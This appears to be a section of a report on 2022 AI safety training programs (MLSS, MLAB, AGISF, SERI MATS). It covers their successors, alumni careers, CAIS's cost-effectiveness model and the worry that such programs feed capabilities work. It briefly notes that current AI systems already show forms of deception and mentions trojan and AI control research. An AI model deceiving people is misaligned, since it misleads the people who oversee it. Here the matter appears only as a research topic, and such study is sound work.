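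MLSS never ran again, though Woodside had expected it to. He wrote in his retrospective that the next MLSS could be even better, and he kept details of the selection process private to avoid influencing future applicants. By July 2023, CAIS was calling MLSS "discontinued" in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. CAIS explained that Intro to ML Safety had replaced MLSS and that it expected the new program to be more cost-effective.

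CAIS did not mention FTX as a reason. The loss of a funder may have mattered, but the November grant was more than ten times what the Future Fund had offered for MLSS, so CAIS could probably have afforded another round if it had wanted one. CAIS also rated MLSS well below some other ways of supporting students in its own models.

The successor to MLSS, Introduction to ML Safety, shared its name with the third part of MLSS, the safety lectures in weeks six to eight. Woodside said CAIS had not made that course for MLSS and would have released it anyway. The name suggests that the successor concentrated on safety and left students to learn machine learning elsewhere. That would fit Woodside's advice to drop the opening weeks of general machine learning, but not his advice to spend longer on deep learning.

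Redwood did not run a third MLAB under its own name after August 2022, and seems never to have explained why. Other organizers planned a two-week version for about ten people in Oxford. Redwood moved on to a bootcamp called REMIX, in which junior researchers studied the inner workings of language models.

Buck Shlegeris, the "Buck" of the MLAB announcements, began to doubt the research REMIX was teaching while the program was under way in December 2022. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he and Greenblatt recall that he spent a week's break alone in the classroom, wondering whether this kind of interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Redwood had planned to teach more interpretability in the second MLAB because its own researchers were working on it. Losing confidence in that work may have weakened the case for another bootcamp, though neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt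 draws the connection.

The format continued in the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. *ARENA*, a web page by someone who studied the program's materials, describes it as based on MLAB. After six rounds, the organizers published *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants* (2025) for a seventh in January and February 2026.

AGISF grew into BlueDot Impact's main business. In the early 2023 round, reading and discussion ran for eight weeks instead of seven, and a four-week project followed. BlueDot later automated most of the administration, which now takes about a fifth of one person's time. It also replaced last-minute volunteers with paid discussion leaders, who each lead five to ten courses. It breaks up groups with poor attendance so that participants are grouped with others who are engaged.

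Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth. After its June 2022 grant, it gave £300,000 for general support. Some time after August 2024, it recommended another $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of its grants. That is about $8.5 million a year, more than four times the entire 2022 grant. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* reports more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. A more recent summary of BlueDot's website on Longterm Wiki lists more than 6,000 alumni, apparently including those from courses on other subjects.

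SERI MATS also kept its main funder. In October and November 2022, as FTX was failing, Open Philanthropy awarded the program three grants worth just over $4 million, one of them for a London branch. The total was four times what it had given for the summer round. The program later dropped SERI from its name. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host credits MATS with some 446 alumni and calls it the largest program of its kind.

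## What became of the participants

### Careers after AGISF and SERI MATS

Of the four programs, only AGISF has a published count of later careers that covers its whole 2022 cohort. BlueDot Impact checked LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs that the 342 people it had offered places were doing work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 (36 percent) were working on AI safety roughly full-time. It estimated from the résumés and career plans in their applications that only 18 had been doing so when they were admitted.

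Many of the 105 newcomers might have entered the field anyway. In their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot believes the course helped these people find suitable jobs sooner and do better in them. The other 20, about 6 percent of the cohort, had intended to do something else or had not planned a career at all, and BlueDot credits the course with bringing them in. The round cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of these 20 people.

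The true cost per career could be higher or lower. BlueDot attributes all 20 careers to the course in its conclusion, but only "most of the 20" earlier in the same post. If the right number were 11, each would have cost about £13,700. ChatGPT also came out ten months after the course began and drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have gone into safety work later even without the course. But some of the 85 might have dropped their tentative plans without it, and the £7,500 figure excludes them.

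BlueDot was also evaluating its own course, and it didn't report the survey's response rate or define AI safety work. Its count leaves out people who studied the curriculum elsewhere, such as Adam Kaufman, who joined a reading group on it at Harvard, went on to MATS and now works at Redwood Research. Asya Bergal, who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes his story in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026).

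SERI MATS has no separate figures on what its summer 2022 scholars went on to do. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from the winter 2021–22 trial to summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46 percent, which implies about 157 alumni. About a fifth of those alumni were summer 2022 scholars. Forty-nine percent of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or in AI control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned system could do. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

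People who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the roughly 85 people who did not reply were doing alignment work, the true share would be about 36 percent, or 22 percent excluding independent researchers. These are minimums, and the real figures are probably well above them. The 36 percent matches AGISF's result only by coincidence, since BlueDot's figure is an estimate for the whole cohort.

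Independent research can also be precarious. One respondent, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me".

Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. 78 percent said these publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. A few respondents thought the program had done them some harm, including one who said it had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community.

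Kidd argues that without a program like MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Some would presumably have succeeded anyway, so even a perfect count of alumni careers would overstate the program's effect. He would prefer an independent evaluation to an internal one, but thinks the evaluators would need serious expertise in AI safety strategy.

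Newer MATS figures give no separate results for the 2022 scholars. MATS found that 61 percent of a group of 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 round, MATS said that about 80 percent of all alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. A 2025 survey drew 123 responses, but its breakdown by cohort starts with later rounds, and MATS warns that the sample is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

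### Careers after MLAB and MLSS

Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants in the January 2022 bootcamp and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job elsewhere in effective altruism instead. Buck and Nadeau note that about two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately. That left nine or ten people, so Redwood may have made offers to about 40 percent of those it could have hired. It also hired three of the teaching assistants.

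MLAB was therefore useful for recruiting, but the hires do not show how much participants learned, because Redwood could watch people work during three weeks of pair programming and may have hired those who were already good. Buck and Nadeau added that several participants were working full-time on alignment by May. Redwood seems never to have published a later count for either round.

Nadeau started as a teaching assistant at a Redwood bootcamp and had three weeks to learn the material. According to Bergal, this led to an internship at Redwood and eventually to a job at Coefficient Giving, where he works on grants for technical AI safety. Bergal chose her examples from people she thought were doing valuable work, so the examples don't show how common such careers are.

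MLAB also influenced people who never attended it, because ARENA combined MLAB's material with a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton. *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants* mentions alumni who became MATS scholars or engineers at organizations such as Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. ARENA assessed the impact of its fourth round, which had 33 participants, mainly through a survey on the last day, which was too early to learn much about careers.

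The published evidence on MLSS also stops at the end of the course. In the compulsory exit survey, 44 of the 63 graduates told Woodside that MLSS had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one thought it less important. Every graduate answered, so the survey doesn't have the main weakness of the MATS survey, but it leaves out the dropouts.

MLSS made some students less keen to do safety research. Woodside did not consider this a failure, because many had come to find out whether the work suited them. First- and second-year university students were more likely than others to say the course had made them feel they were a good fit for it. One graduate wrote that MLSS had "definitely altered the course of my career", while another was "still fairly unsure".

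Woodside wrote that "the real test of our program" would be a later survey of what students were doing. CAIS planned it for spring 2023, when most of the graduates would still have been at university. Neither the survey's results nor any count of the graduates' later jobs appears to be public. CAIS published a list of the graduates and their final projects, so someone could still look them up, as BlueDot did with its alumni.

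### CAIS's model of MLSS

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published by CAIS, estimates how much research MLSS could be expected to produce. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, or 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability for the ML research community. The scientist is assumed to work now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a system.

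Other research counts for more or less than this. An hour of a PhD student's work is worth a tenth of a scientist's hour, for example, and a professor's is worth ten. The model adds up each participant's research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI) dt

CAIS calculates this with and without the program. The difference is the program's counterfactual effect, which CAIS divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

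It illustrates the method with an imaginary program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years, from graduation in two years' time until retirement. With every other factor set to 1, that gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 for all ten. Without the program they would have worked on topics with no relevance to safety, so the program gets credit for all 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

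CAIS then replaced these simple assumptions one group at a time. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each step for a student group at a top university, stipends for undergraduates doing safety research, and MLSS.

| Factors added | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and number of students | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career, and type of job | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
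| Ability and relevance of research | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The first MLSS figure is based on the $330,000 budget and the same 1.16 QARYs per student, which implies about 55 students. The figure rose to 270 after CAIS estimated how likely students were to pursue safety research seriously, get into a top PhD program and find a job at a leading research institution. It then rose to 1,000, mainly because CAIS considers some topics far more relevant than adversarial robustness. Research on trojans, for instance, is given ten times the weight.

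The last step cut the figure to 19, or 6.4 QARYs for the whole program. CAIS treats research a year from now as 20 percent less valuable than research today. At that rate, work done ten years from now is worth 11 percent as much, and most MLSS students would do their research years after graduating. The figure for stipends fell by about the same factor of 50. The figure for the student group fell by a factor of only about 20, because the group included PhD students who would produce research sooner.

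The stipends scored 18 times as high as MLSS, and the table suggests that this gap was due more to cost and career prospects than to the relevance of students' later research. The stipends' lower cost per student accounts for a factor of about three, and better career prospects for slightly more than another three. Ability and relevance together account for less than two. CAIS, however, says MLSS suffered most from how little it changed the relevance of students' research, which is plausible because nearly all the graduates had come across effective altruism or AI safety before.

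CAIS also compared these programs with paying researchers directly. It estimated that funding an exceptionally able PhD student to work on trojans would produce 35 QARYs per $1 million, nearly twice its estimate for MLSS.

The results are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. CAIS calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses". People supplied most of these after brief thought, and CAIS later adjusted them. It acknowledges that a program's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research is relevant. One reader asked CAIS to say which inputs were its own opinions and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys.

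Some separate evidence supports the high rating for student groups. Bergal reports a 2023 survey of people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter of them named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the survey left out people the groups had failed to influence, so it cannot be used to estimate how often they succeed.

CAIS did not model AGISF, MLAB or SERI MATS, so its figure for MLSS cannot show whether any of them was a better use of money.

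### Ranking programs by cost per researcher

A simpler comparison would divide each program's cost by the number of participants who went on to work in the field. AGISF spent about $1,600 per such participant. SERI MATS spent between about $55,000 and $120,000, assuming the summer 2022 scholars entered the field at the same rate as alumni of the first four rounds overall. By this measure, AGISF looks at least 30 times cheaper.

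However, these figures also count people who would have entered the field anyway, and the programs started with very different people. SERI wanted scholars who already knew roughly what AGISF taught, so AGISF may have contributed to some of its successes. Anyone who took both can appear in both totals. Kidd took the first AGISF course and the SERI MATS trial before he helped run MATS.

CAIS supports ranking programs because explicit models make people state their assumptions, and it asked those who disagreed to propose their own models. It thinks a program with a low score may still have value, because its models may miss important interactions between programs. For example, a beginners' course could score badly and still supply a mentorship program with most of its best applicants.

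Rankings across career stages also depend on how the value of research changes with when it is done. CAIS justifies its 20 percent discount on later research by arguing that early researchers can shape a small field before it grows. Others think the most useful safety work will need more advanced models, so later research could be worth more. CAIS replies that current systems already show forms of deception and that much of today's work should carry over to future systems.

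The disputed discount can change the ranking even among student programs. In CAIS's model, the student group ranks first if the discount is very high and tied for last if it is very low. CAIS expects comparisons between student and professional programs to be even less reliable.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on Bergal's article in 2026. One commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and thought perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI's research ability. This commenter would already give lower priority to the early stages of the pipeline. Another replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so only programs for much younger students lose much of their value. Others pointed out that policy and communications work depends less on research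 skill.

If the first commenter is right, MLSS would have been a poor investment, since half its graduates still had years of university ahead of them. This concern would apply less to AGISF, because it also admitted people who could change jobs quickly. A single figure for cost per researcher doesn't reflect this difference, so it is more useful for comparing programs that admit similar people.

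### Training people for AI companies

Critics also worry that these programs train people who then help make AI more capable. MATS responded in May 2023 that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The typical scholar was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship. It required knowledge of AI safety and noted that MLAB had not.

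MATS guessed that the benefit of one more typical scholar working on safety would offset the harm of 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and much capabilities work achieved little. By that estimate, even a program that sent a few people in each cohort to capabilities jobs would do more good than harm. The conclusion depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

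In the 2024 alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities. MATS later identified two more alumni from the same rounds who worked on capabilities but had answered after the cutoff. Two of the three worked at Anthropic, at least one of them on pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to MATS, the third described work on "AI safety-boosting startups", so the "capabilities" label does not always mean making models more powerful.

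The true proportion may be much higher. A commenter on Bergal's article, apparently from MATS, wrote that the program's longer-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, which would put about 11 percent of those two groups in capabilities. The commenter still thought MATS did far more good than harm, because they had come to believe that one new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers.

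Another commenter objected more broadly that if attempts to recruit people to work on AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the harm could outweigh everything else such efforts have achieved. Someone replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the wider movement concerned about AI's dangers as a benefit. The same person thought training programs now make little difference to the speed of AI development because so much money and talent goes into it anyway, an argument that defends today's programs better than the earliest ones.

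Job titles cannot settle the matter either, because safety research can also make AI more useful. Kidd told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and which also helped turn language models into popular products. He was undecided whether that research had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He also argued that some safety research was impossible until more capable models existed.

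MATS's claim that its scholars would have worked in AI anyway applies less well to MLSS, which was open to undergraduates with no ML training. Many could still have chosen another career, although some had already used ML in a job. MLAB's participants were closer to employment and learned skills that AI companies wanted. Neither CAIS nor Redwood seems to have published how many participants went on to capabilities work. BlueDot counted only the AGISF alumni working on safety and did not say what the other 219 were doing.
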